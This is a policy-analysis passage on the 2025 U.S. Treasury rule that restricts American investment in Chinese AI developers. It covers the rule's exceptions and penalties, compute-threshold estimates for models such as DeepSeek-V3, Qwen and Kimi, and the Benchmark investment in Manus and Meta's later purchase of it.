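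The recusal provision does not restrict what an American does after a fund invests. Suppose an American partner at a Singapore fund recuses from the decision to buy a stake in a Chinese AI developer, and the other partners go ahead. The rule allows the American to keep working at the fund. Nothing in the recusal provision stops the same partner from coaching the founders a month later or introducing them to engineers in California, which is the help that the White House was worried about.

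### Notices and penalties

An investor has 30 days after completing a notifiable deal to report it. The notice must give the price, the commercial reason for the deal, the investor's shares and board seats, and the company's listed activities and known customers. It need not describe any advice, introductions or recruits that the investor intends to provide. The notices therefore give the government some of the data that CSET had wanted it to collect, but more about money and control than about know-how.

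Investors must also keep supporting documents for ten years, including pitch decks and marketing letters. These documents may reveal more, because venture firms like to advertise their help, but officials see them only if they ask. The U.S. Treasury says investors should expect only an acknowledgement of a notice, although it may ask questions.

The maximum civil penalty for a violation is twice the value of the deal or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum was $368,136 when the Treasury issued the rule, and it rises with inflation. A fund that unlawfully bought a $20 million stake would risk a penalty of up to $40 million. Wilful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury takes voluntary disclosure into account, and its enforcement guidance lists other mitigating and aggravating factors, according to Gibson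 Dunn's *U.S. Outbound Investment Goes Live with Treasury Providing Additional Clarity*.

The department can also force the investor to sell. A sale would end the investor's financial reason to help the company, but the founders would keep whatever they had already learned. An investor can request a national interest exemption for a prohibited deal, but the department expects to grant one only in exceptional circumstances.

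### Exceptions and the limit on influence

The most important exceptions are for investments that usually involve little contact with the company. Americans may buy securities traded on an exchange or over the counter in any country, as well as shares in index funds, mutual funds and similar funds registered in the United States. Derivatives are also exempt if they carry no right to acquire the Chinese company's shares or assets. The Treasury Department said it narrowed the rule partly to spare routine financial activity that was unlikely to pass on intangible benefits along with the money.

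The rule also exempts limited partners in a foreign fund if they commit no more than $2 million in total to the fund and any vehicles that invest alongside it. They may commit any amount if the fund promises in a binding contract not to use their money for covered deals. The endowment could put $50 million into a HongShan fund that gave this promise, and the fund could still use other investors' money to buy into an AI developer. This is a fairly weak restriction on money, but limited partners rarely teach founders anything.

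An investor loses all these exceptions if the investment gives it rights in the Chinese company beyond "standard minority shareholder protections". These protections, meant to stop majority owners from cheating small ones, include the power to block a sale of nearly all the company's assets, a voluntary bankruptcy, or contracts between the company and its majority investors. They can also let a small shareholder buy enough new shares to keep its percentage and veto changes to the rights of its own class of shares. The rule's list is not exhaustive, but the right to appoint a director is not a standard protection.

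This condition is the rule's main way of separating investments that provide only money from those that also give the investor influence. Because of it, the rule covers investments made under the usual venture contract, which includes a board seat and vetoes over important decisions, even if the shares trade on an exchange. The exception for listed shares has no percentage limit, so a large holding with ordinary rights can qualify, although Treasury has warned that a controlling stake may not.

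It is not always clear which investments count as passive. Under earlier guidance, some investors had to keep their holdings in certain countries small, because shareholders there can make proposals once they hold a stake of 3 percent, or even less. Cleary Gottlieb reported that in December 2025 the Treasury Department decided that this right was consistent with passive investment, and that it could include nominating a director but not appointing one.

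The condition depends on the investor's rights, though, and an investor can give advice without having a right to do so. A founder may take a call from a famous investor who owns 2 percent of the company's listed shares and has no board seat. The investor keeps the exception however good the advice is.

Several other exceptions do not depend on minority protections at all, and some of them leave room for a great deal of know-how:

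- An American employee of a covered Chinese company may receive shares or options as pay. An engineer who has trained large models in California could join a Beijing developer and become a part-owner.
- An American parent may finance a subsidiary it controls in China, provided the money supports work outside the listed activities or maintains listed work that the subsidiary was already doing before 2 January 2025. The parent's engineers may know far more about the technology than any venture investor does.
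- An investor may meet a binding commitment that it made to a fund before the rule took effect. Since venture funds usually run for ten years, some of this money could reach Chinese companies well into the 2030s. A signed agreement to invest directly in a company does not qualify.

The rule also allows an American to buy out every Chinese owner of a company, provided the company is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards.

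### One fund and one Chinese developer

Suppose an American venture fund wants to work with a Chinese AI developer whose shares trade in Hong Kong. The fund knows that the developer's latest model is in the prohibited tier. It considers four options.

| What the fund does | Position under the 2025 rule | Know-how likely to reach the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 8 percent of the shares, with the right to appoint a director | Prohibited | Regular advice, help with hiring, introductions |
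| Buys 1 percent on the exchange, with ordinary shareholder rights | Lawful | Almost none |
| Commits $1.5 million as a limited partner to a Singapore fund, which then buys the 8 percent and the board seat | Lawful | Almost none from the American fund; the Singapore fund gives its own help |
| Buys nothing, while one of its partners advises the founders free of charge | Lawful | Possibly as much as with the board seat |

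The right to appoint a director makes the 8 percent stake unlawful. If the fund bought the same shares on the exchange, with ordinary rights, it could rely on the exception for listed securities.

The investment through Singapore is lawful because it is small. At $3 million, it would be prohibited if the American fund knew the Singapore fund was likely to invest in Chinese AI, unless the Singapore fund had promised not to use the money for such deals. The American partners would also have to stay out of the Singapore fund's decision to buy the stake.

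Free advice is lawful because giving it is not a covered transaction. The partner could spend a day a week with the founders, review their plans, find them a head of engineering and introduce them to customers. But the fund would have to be careful about payment, because a promise of shares later could count as a right to acquire equity, and the rule also forbids arrangements meant to evade it.

Founders can ignore an unpaid adviser, who, unlike a director, cannot vote to replace the chief executive. Without the investment, the developer also cannot tell customers and other funds that a well-known American firm has risked its own money on the company. Most of the know-how can still reach the developer lawfully, but the fund has little reason to give away a partner's time when it would no longer profit from doing so.

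### Help that involves no investment

A Chinese company with enough money can provide the missing incentive by paying for advice. The U.S. Treasury states that consulting, technology licensing and procurement contracts fall outside the programme unless the parties use them to evade it. Tim Fist described American venture firms paying people from leading AI laboratories to advise the companies the firms backed. The 2025 rule would not stop a Chinese developer from hiring the same people directly, though the developer would have to find them without an American investor's contacts, and they might refuse.

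American banks may also help a covered company sell its shares to the public. According to Cleary Gottlieb's account of the December 2025 guidance, the rule does not cover this work as long as the bank acquires no unlisted securities. Preparing a company for a stock-market listing is one of the management skills American investors used to teach Chinese founders.

Employment may matter more than investment for technical know-how. The rule does not stop an American from working at a company that receives a prohibited investment. An engineer who joins a Chinese developer full-time can correct mistakes as they happen, which a venture partner who attends a monthly board meeting can rarely do.

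The Treasury's guidance does not mention research collaboration, but collaboration alone is not on the list of covered transactions. An American and a Chinese laboratory that write a paper together, exchange researchers or share a method for preparing training data have not bought equity or made a loan. If they set up a jointly owned company to develop a listed system, the rule would treat it as a joint venture, although an informal partnership between the same people could pass on just as much know-how.

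### Why the Treasury regulated transactions

A commenter on the draft rule argued that the Treasury was in practice trying to regulate access to expertise and professional networks. The commenter considered such access "sharing of information", which the president cannot prohibit under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the legal basis of Biden's order. The act excludes the import and export of "information or informational materials" from the president's powers.

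The Treasury Department replied that the rule regulated transactions, not information. It wrote that giving a Chinese company access to expertise or professional networks was not a covered transaction, so the rule did not apply. This was probably the safest legal answer. It also meant that a programme created largely because of intangible benefits left Americans free to provide those benefits as long as they did not invest.

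The department also had practical reasons for this choice. It wanted a narrow rule that investors could follow without much guidance. A share purchase has a date, a price, named parties and a contract, so investors can tell when the rule applies and officials can check afterwards. A conversation about how to keep a training run stable may leave no record, so a ban on useful conversations with Chinese AI developers would have been hard to follow and very hard to enforce. It would also have affected academics, employees and friends as well as investors.

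The best argument for controlling transactions is that they give investors a reason to help. Venture capitalists spend their time on companies they partly own, and the airline study by Bernstein and colleagues found that the benefit of closer contact came mainly from lead investors. If the ban keeps American funds from becoming lead investors in Chinese AI developers, it probably also prevents a lot of advice that nobody would give without a stake in the company. This effect is hard to measure because it consists of advice that was never given.

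Reputation and easier access to further funding depend heavily on the investment itself, so the ban should largely remove them. Sustained management advice depends on it somewhat less, since a company can pay a consultant. Technical know-how depends on it least, because the people who have most of it are engineers, who can be employees, consultants or co-authors. The 2025 rule is therefore likely to be weakest against the kind of know-how that matters most for training advanced models.

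According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), opponents of the new restrictions argue that existing sanctions and export controls can deal with the risks, while supporters believe new measures are needed to counter Chinese policies that encourage and require technology transfer. Export controls do apply to controlled technical data whether or not anyone invests, and complying with one set of rules does not exempt an American from the other.

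The Commerce Department's export regulations also restrict certain "support" by US persons, even when no American goods or data are involved. Americans need a licence for services or employment that they know may assist weapons-of-mass-destruction programmes or China's military-intelligence bodies. Since October 2022 the regulations have also restricted some kinds of help to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. An American who advised a developer on a system for Chinese military intelligence could therefore break the law without owning any shares in the developer. The same person could ordinarily give general advice to a company training a large commercial chatbot, provided the advice included no controlled technology, even if the 2025 rule banned Americans from investing in that company.

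## The compute thresholds tested on Chinese models

The 2025 rule either bans Americans from investing in such a chatbot company or only requires them to report the investment, usually depending on how much computation the company used to train its largest model. Several Chinese developers publish enough about their models for anyone to estimate this with simple arithmetic. The estimates put their best-known models from 2024 to early 2026 in the notifiable tier, although one came very close to the threshold for a ban.

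### What counts as an AI system

The U.S. Treasury defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, for goals that people have set. The system must use data to perceive its environment, turn those perceptions into a model through automated statistical analysis, and use the model to classify, predict, recommend or decide. Language models and spam filters both fit this description. The definition also covers any software, hardware or tool that runs even partly on such a system, which may include a robot vacuum cleaner.

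Commenters objected that the definition did not distinguish dangerous products from harmless ones. The department kept the definition, which it had taken from Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety, and relied on other parts of the rule to make that distinction.

The word "develop" is one of those parts. It covers every stage before serial production, including design research and prototype testing. It also covers "substantive modification" of somebody else's product, which means a change that improves or repurposes what the product can do or affects its security, but not routine maintenance.

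The two tiers then sort developers by what their systems are for and how much compute went into them.

| Test | Prohibited | Notifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Military, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Systems designed exclusively for such a use, or that the developer intends for one | Other systems designed for such a use |
| Other listed uses | None | Systems the developer intends for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (trial attacks that look for weaknesses) or the control of robots |
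| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^23 operations |
| Training compute, if the data are mainly biological sequences such as DNA or proteins | More than 10^24 operations | More than 10^23 operations |

A system falls under the ban if it meets any one of the tests, so a small face-recognition system that its developer intends for mass surveillance is covered however little compute it took to train.

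Commenters complained that investors would struggle to tell a system "designed" for military use from one designed "exclusively" for it. The department suggested looking at the developer's funding, customers, test results and training data. It added that because of the compute thresholds, investors would sometimes not need to make the distinction.

### How the department chose the figures

The June 2024 proposal listed alternative thresholds of 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 operations for notification and 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 for the ban, as the law firm WilmerHale (2024) shows in a comparison of the draft and final texts. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the proposal listed 10^23 or 10^24 for the ban. The department eventually chose 10^23 for notification, 10^25 for the general ban and 10^24 for the ban on biological models.

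Several commenters had asked for a ban starting at 10^26 operations, the most lenient threshold under consideration and the one in Biden's AI order. One pointed out that developers had already used 10^25 operations for some widely available commercial models. The U.S. Treasury replied that it had considered how many large models existed at each level, where they came from, how compute was likely to grow, and what government experts advised. It concluded that its thresholds for the ban would cover "a number of models" from China whose scale and capability mattered for national security, but it didn't name any.

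Officials set the notification threshold at 10^23 operations based on how many publicly known Chinese models it would cover, which put it at the lower end of the range for large models then available. The threshold therefore reflects how many companies officials wanted to hear about. The department offered no evidence that a model becomes dangerous at 10^23 operations, or at 10^25.

### The estimate for named models

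The rule does not prescribe a way to count operations. For language models, researchers usually estimate the total like this:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. For each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Most large Chinese models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a small part of the network, so the formula counts only the parameters that are active for that token.

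DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives the same total, which is 33 times the notification threshold and a third of the prohibition threshold. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, a week before the rule took effect. Under the compute thresholds alone, an American fund could have bought a stake in the company the following month, provided it notified the Treasury.

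The table repeats the sum for other models, using figures from their developers.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba, September 2024) | 72.7 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba, April 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
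| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu, July 2025) | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, January 2026) | 32 billion | About 30.5 trillion, including K2's | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu, February 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion | More than 32 trillion | At least 9.4 × 10^24 |

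Based on compute, all eight models are notifiable and none is prohibited. All of them would be prohibited if the department had chosen its strictest alternative for the ban, 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have crossed the actual threshold for the ban if it had been trained on about 34 trillion tokens.

Leading American models were already past the threshold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* lists 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 2.1 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5.

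The compute test does not always determine whether an investment is prohibited. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List, one of its blacklists, in January 2025, so Americans may not make a covered investment in the company, even though its GLM-5 model used less compute than DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Some developers do not publish enough information to estimate their models' training compute. Alibaba said that Qwen3-Max, its flagship model of September 2025, had more than a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but it did not say how many parameters were active. With that many tokens, a model crosses the ban's threshold of 10^25 operations at about 46 billion active parameters. Qwen3-Max used about 7 × 10^24 operations if it activated the same share of its parameters as Kimi K2, and about 2 × 10^25 if it activated the same share as Qwen3-235B-A22B. Outsiders cannot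 tell which estimate is closer, so they cannot determine whether Qwen3-Max crossed the threshold.

BioMap, a Beijing company, trained its 100-billion-parameter protein model xTrimoPGLM on a trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10^23 operations. An investment in BioMap would have been prohibited under the 10^23 alternative for biological models, but is only notifiable under the final rule's higher threshold.

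### Training that the formula misses

The formula covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. This is training in any ordinary sense, so its compute presumably counts. The rule does not make clear whether that includes the compute used to write and score the answers, or only the compute used to adjust the parameters.

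European developers have more guidance on how to count compute. Under the EU's guidelines, they can calculate it from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they reached in practice. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies this method to every stage of training. Its count for reinforcement learning includes 32 separate chips used only to run the model that scored the answers.

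Counting the compute used after pre-training can push a model that is near the threshold over it. DeepSeek reported that training its R1 reasoning model from V3 took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 percent of what V3's pre-training took. For the later V3.2, it reported that later stages used more than 10 percent as much compute as pre-training. An extra 10 percent would take DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 9.4 × 10^24 operations to just over 10^25. Whether Americans may invest in DeepSeek at all could therefore depend on how compute is counted, which the Treasury has not specified.

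The U.S. Treasury set a strict rule for models derived from other models. If a developer combines several models, it must add up the compute that went into each, and if it transfers knowledge from one model to another, it must count the compute for both. The usual method of transfer is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one.

Counting the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher could put DeepSeek over the threshold for the ban. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and DeepSeek later denied any deliberate copying. If DeepSeek had distilled GPT-4 into V3, the two models' combined training compute would be about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the threshold. To know whether the ban applied, an American investor would have had to resolve the two companies' dispute about what was in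 the training data.

Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Suppose a Shanghai start-up fine-tunes Llama 3.1-405B to read medical records and sells the result to hospitals. If that is a substantive modification, as it probably is, the start-up has developed an AI system whose compute includes all 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train Llama, and Americans may not invest. They could still invest in DeepSeek, which knew how to train a comparable model from scratch. The policy is meant to hold back know-how, but here it would block investment in the company that has shown less of it.

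The start-up would fall outside the rules if it adapted Llama only for internal, non-commercial use and not for any of a short list of sensitive purposes. The case of the Chinese start-up Manus raised the separate question of whether the rules cover companies that build products on other firms' models without modifying them.

Synthetic data, or training text written by a model, is the least settled case. A commenter asked the department to confirm that the compute used to generate such text would count. The department's reply covered combined models and knowledge transfer but did not mention generated text. Generating text takes little compute, about two operations per active parameter for each token. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could write a trillion tokens with about 7 × 10^22 operations. It is unclear whether training on those tokens amounts to transferring knowledge from the model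 that wrote them. If it does, that model's entire training compute would also count, which is a much larger amount.

### What an investor can know about future compute

The rule applies to companies doing listed work at the time of the deal. It also covers a new company that has not trained anything yet if it seeks American money specifically to start such work. The U.S. Treasury warned that a company cannot avoid the rule by pausing its listed work while it raises money and resuming afterwards.

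That purpose will often be fairly obvious, since AI developers raise money largely to pay for compute. DeepSeek reported that pre-training V3 took 2.66 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which it priced at $2 an hour. At the same efficiency, a run of 10^23 operations would cost about $160,000 and a run of 10^25 about $16 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. The first is a small expense for a start-up by the industry's standards, and one good funding round would cover the second.

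A careful fund would therefore ask the founders how many chips they had rented and how large a model they planned to train. Those plans may change within months. If founders who honestly expected to stay at 10^24 operations train a model with 2 × 10^25 the following year, the fund keeps its stake and can go on helping them.

One commenter proposed a test that depends less on founders' intentions. It would have banned investment in the computing clusters needed to train the most advanced models, identified by their theoretical capacity and connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. The department said it would consider something similar in a later update. Officials can inspect a cluster more easily than a founder's plans, but a start-up that rents its chips may not own a cluster.

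Investors pass on know-how through advice and recruiting, which probably help most before a company has trained a large model. Sequoia's Chinese arm put its $30 million into Moonshot within about a year of the company's founding in 2023, well before Kimi K2. If the rule had applied then, there might have been no finished model to measure, and the deal's legality could have depended on how the founders said they would use the money.

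### The case for and against a numerical line

The main argument for a compute threshold is that people can apply it. One commenter told the department that, despite its limitations, a threshold was easier to administer than other criteria. An investor with a developer's technical report can often calculate a model's compute in a minute, whereas judging what a chatbot is "designed" for may take weeks and still produce the wrong answer.

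A compute threshold also keeps the rule narrow, because many AI companies adapt small models or build products around them, and most of these companies have no training run near 10^25 operations. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) records only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, for chips and AI together. This suggests a light burden, but the count leaves out deals that investors abandoned, and the department was also monitoring investments that might have gone unreported.

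Critics reply that compute is becoming a less reliable measure of what a model can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how better training methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of capability. It quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *The Closing Window* (2026) says that a training threshold works only as long as models below it remain safe.

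Training Llama 3.1-405B took more than 11 times as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat the Llama model on most tests. By that account, DeepSeek had matched a model well above the compute threshold with one well below it before the ban took effect. Alibaba likewise reported that Qwen3-235B-A22B's base model outperformed Qwen2.5-72B's on every benchmark it ran, with about 40 percent less compute by the formula.

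Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it work on each question for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that none imposes obligations based on compute used this way. The 2025 rule has the same gap because it counts only operations used in training.

The ban still had some force despite gains in efficiency, because Chinese developers were using those gains to train larger models. DeepSeek's estimated compute nearly tripled between V3 and V4-Pro, and another increase of that size would take the company far over the threshold. The department could also have lowered it, since the rule requires periodic reviews, but the 2024 thresholds were still in force in December 2026.

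*Beyond Training* still considers thresholds useful as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations roughly this way. It presumes that a model above that figure poses a systemic risk and imposes extra duties on its developer. The Treasury's notification threshold is also a filter, and a mistake there means some paperwork for an investor. The ban threshold doesn't allow for a closer look, so a mistake there either blocks a harmless deal or lets an American help a leading developer.

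Using compute to control know-how has a deeper problem that a lower threshold would not have solved. Much of what an experienced engineer can teach an AI developer is how to train a better model with the same number of operations, or an equally good one with fewer. A company that learns this may need less compute for its next model, which keeps it further below the threshold for the ban.

In October 2026 the department proposed replacing the compute thresholds with a ban covering all AI systems, arguing that the technology was moving too fast for any single benchmark, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*.

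## Benchmark's investment in Manus

The compute thresholds work best for companies that train their own large models. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, built its product mainly on other companies' models. When the American venture firm Benchmark invested in it in 2025, it was unclear whether the 2025 rule covered the deal. Within a year and a half, Manus had moved to Singapore, joined Meta, and then left on Beijing's orders.

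### The investment and the Treasury's inquiry

Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent, which is a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. A user could ask for a market study, and Manus would browse the web, analyse what it found and write the report.

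Benchmark then led a $75 million funding round that valued the company at half a billion dollars, according to TechCrunch's *The US is reviewing Benchmark's investment into Chinese AI startup Manus*. The new investors therefore got about 13 to 15 percent of the company, depending on whether the valuation included their money. Benchmark makes relatively few investments, and its early ones included eBay, Twitter, Uber and Snap, so its name alone had some value to a young company.

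Other American investors objected publicly. Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital wrote that the deal "makes zero sense". Delian Asparouhov of Founders Fund called Benchmark's partners "assets to China", though he said he was not calling them Chinese assets.

On 9 May 2025, Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* reported that, after this criticism, the Treasury had sent Benchmark an inquiry asking whether the new restrictions covered the investment and, if not, why not. Benchmark had not notified the Treasury of the deal because several law firms had advised that it did not have to. It had not yet responded when Semafor published the article.

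The outcome of the inquiry is unclear. Rhodium Group wrote in October 2026 that the Treasury had struggled to justify its review, but it linked only to Semafor's article, which came out before Benchmark had replied. In a November 2025 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), senators were still asking Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent how his department was carrying out the programme. Manus had an American owner before the end of that year.

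### The sale to Meta and the Chinese ban

In the summer of 2025 the company closed its offices in China, laid off employees there and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the move as a way to bypass the American investment restrictions. But the founders already had a company in Singapore, so the main change in 2025 was where they and their staff worked. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* gives the registration number of that company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., which operates Manus. Singapore company numbers begin with the year of registration, which in this case is 2023.

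On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Meta paid more than $2 billion, about four times the valuation in Benchmark's round. By then Manus had annual revenue of more than $100 million, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta's Deal Falls Through* (2026). Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, said the sale would not change how the company worked or made decisions.

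On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of Meta's purchase of Manus, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports that on 27 April an office under the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, banned the purchase and ordered the parties to revoke it. The announcement gave no reasons. The next day a foreign ministry spokesperson added only that China makes such decisions in accordance with its laws. Meta said the deal had complied fully with applicable law.

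Meta had by then owned Manus for four months. In June, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that Meta had cut all operational and data-sharing ties with the start-up. On 11 August, Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had created since the sale. According to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026), Manus attributed the change to regulatory requirements "in specific parts of the world".

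Manus did not simply return to its position before the sale. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that early investors, including HSG (HongShan, formerly Sequoia's Chinese arm), ZhenFund and Tencent, planned to buy Manus for $2 billion. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

At the start of September, Xiao and his co-founders, Zhang Tao and Ji Yichao, were running Manus again, but its ownership remained unsettled, according to *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026). In October, *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) reported a $500 million financing. Manus, which had left China to find American money and customers, was now competing as part of the Chinese industry.

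### Whether Manus developed an AI system

Benchmark's lawyers argued, first, that Manus was a "wrapper", a product built around existing models. According to Semafor, Manus used Anthropic's Claude, models from Alibaba and possibly others, and it fine-tuned some of them. The lawyers argued that a company that does not train the models it uses does not advance AI in China.

Manus's agent counts as an AI system because it runs on models, but whether Manus "develops" it is harder to settle. After commenters complained, the Treasury Department added a note saying that a company using someone else's model is a developer only if it does development work on the model itself. Manus doesn't change Claude by sending it a question and acting on the answer, so the lawyers were right about that part of the product.

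Fine-tuning is the weak point in their argument. The rule exempts fine-tuning only for internal, non-commercial use, and Manus sold its agent to the public. If fine-tuning never counted as development, the exemption would serve little purpose, so at least some commercial fine-tuning must count as development.

Manus probably fine-tuned Alibaba's models, since Alibaba lets anyone download many of its models and Anthropic does not. If this was a substantive modification, Alibaba's training compute counts too. With 18 trillion training tokens, as for Qwen2.5-72B, a model crosses the notification threshold at less than a billion parameters:

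6 × (0.93 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^23

Even a very small Alibaba model could therefore have made Benchmark's deal notifiable if Manus was a Chinese company. Semafor did not name the models that Manus had fine-tuned or describe how much Manus had changed them.

Under a stricter reading, Manus's agent would be a combination of several models, and Claude's training would count as well. If that training took more than 10^25 operations, as GPT-4's did by Epoch AI's estimate, Benchmark's investment would have been illegal.

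| Reading of Manus's work | Compute that counts | Result if Manus was Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| It only used other firms' models | None | Outside the rule |
| It developed the Alibaba models that it fine-tuned | What went into those models | Probably notifiable |
| It developed a system combining all its models | What went into Claude as well | Prohibited if the total exceeds 10^25 |

The last reading is too broad. The ban would then cover any Chinese start-up that fine-tuned one small model and also paid to use a leading American one, so the department's note on other firms' models would have little effect. The middle reading fits the text best, as long as the fine-tuning was more than trivial.

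Critics gave the lawyers a different answer, arguing that a wrapper can advance AI. Ji Yichao, the company's chief scientist, wrote that its agent had shown "emergent capabilities". In 2024 he had published open models meant to reproduce OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Semafor pointed out that much recent progress had come from running models many times on a problem, and less from training. With more funding, Manus might have improved such methods.

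This point about technology is reasonable, but neither side's version of it settles the legal question. The rule covers companies that develop listed systems, whether or not they advance the field. It could cover a start-up that fine-tunes an old model for sale and exclude one that discovers a much better way to make an agent plan and check its work. The rule has no test for the know-how in Manus's agent, which lay mostly in how the agent directed other companies' models.

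### Whether Manus was a Chinese company

The lawyers also concluded that Manus was not technically Chinese. Its parent company was registered in the Cayman Islands, and its employees worked in the United States, Singapore and Japan as well as China. It kept its data outside China, on servers run by Western companies.

Most of these facts matter little under the rule's tests for a covered foreign person. None of the tests concerns where a company keeps its data, and a company registered in the Cayman Islands can still be Chinese by headquarters, management or ownership. The U.S. Treasury defines a company's principal place of business as the primary location from which its managers direct, control or coordinate its activities. When Benchmark invested, the company still had its Beijing and Wuhan offices. If Xiao and his colleagues ran it mainly from either of them, that alone made it a Chinese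 company under the rule.

Manus's ownership also suggests that it counted as Chinese. The new investors received at most about 15 percent, which left at least 85 percent with the founders, HSG, ZhenFund, Tencent and any other earlier shareholders. Even if none of the new investors was Chinese, Manus would still have counted as Chinese unless non-Chinese shareholders also held more than about 40 percent of the rest. That seems unlikely for a start-up with Chinese founders and several prominent Chinese backers.

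The rule assigns an investment fund to the country from which its general partner directs it, regardless of where the limited partners live. If HSG's partners ran their fund from Beijing or Hong Kong, its whole stake counted as Chinese, even if American endowments had supplied most of the money.

The founders also could not change the count by moving out of China. A commenter asked the Treasury Department to exclude Chinese citizens who no longer ordinarily live in China. The department refused because it thought that they might keep their ties to China and that Chinese law could still compel them to disclose information. A founder who moves to Singapore but keeps Chinese citizenship therefore still counts as Chinese under the rule, unless he or she also becomes an American citizen or permanent resident.

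Moving a company's legal home to another country is thus a less reliable way around the rule than China Money Network suggests. Registering elsewhere does little by itself. Moving the managers as well removes another ground for treating the company as Chinese, but the rule still covers the company until Chinese shareholders own less than half of it and hold less than half of the board's votes. Manus's move also came too late to affect Benchmark's investment, because the rule applies to the facts at the time of the deal, so it could have helped only with later American investors. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed a wider test, which Rhodium Group thinks is probably meant to prevent another case like Manus.

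Only one of Benchmark's two arguments had to be right. The argument about nationality looks weak on the reported facts, and the argument about development depends on how much Manus had changed Alibaba's models. A cautious investor would have had enough doubt to file a notice, which would not have stopped the deal. Semafor's reporter considered the investment defensible but thought the lack of a notice suggested a problem with the process. The rule leaves the first judgment to the investor, and in this case officials asked questions only after Benchmark's rivals had complained in public.

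### Which way the know-how moved

The White House had worried that American investors would pass know-how to Chinese companies. The reports on Manus contain almost no evidence that Benchmark did so. They describe Benchmark's money and reputation, but no advice it gave, engineers it found or customers it introduced. It may have done all of these things privately, as venture firms usually do. The American technology Manus most needed was Claude, which it obtained as a customer, and the 2025 rule does not restrict such purchases.

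The company then moved from China to Singapore, and the founders took the product and their experience of building it with them. The employees they laid off could take their own experience to other Chinese companies, so moving a company abroad can leave much of its know-how behind.

Meta then bought the company, and know-how began to move towards the United States. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) reported that the deal had drawn criticism for leaking technology to the Americans. The 2025 rule would probably have allowed the purchase even if Manus still counted as Chinese, because the rule exempts Americans who buy out every Chinese owner. This exception fits the rule's logic, since the Chinese owners no longer gain from the investor's help.

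Beijing's order could reverse the sale but could not erase everything people had learned. Any Meta engineers who had worked with Manus's agent kept what they knew about it. Manus's founders also kept what they had learned during their months inside one of the largest American AI companies when they returned to the Chinese industry, which is less comfortable for Washington. No report describes what either side learned. Xiao's statement that Manus would carry on as before suggests that the two companies had not integrated very deeply.

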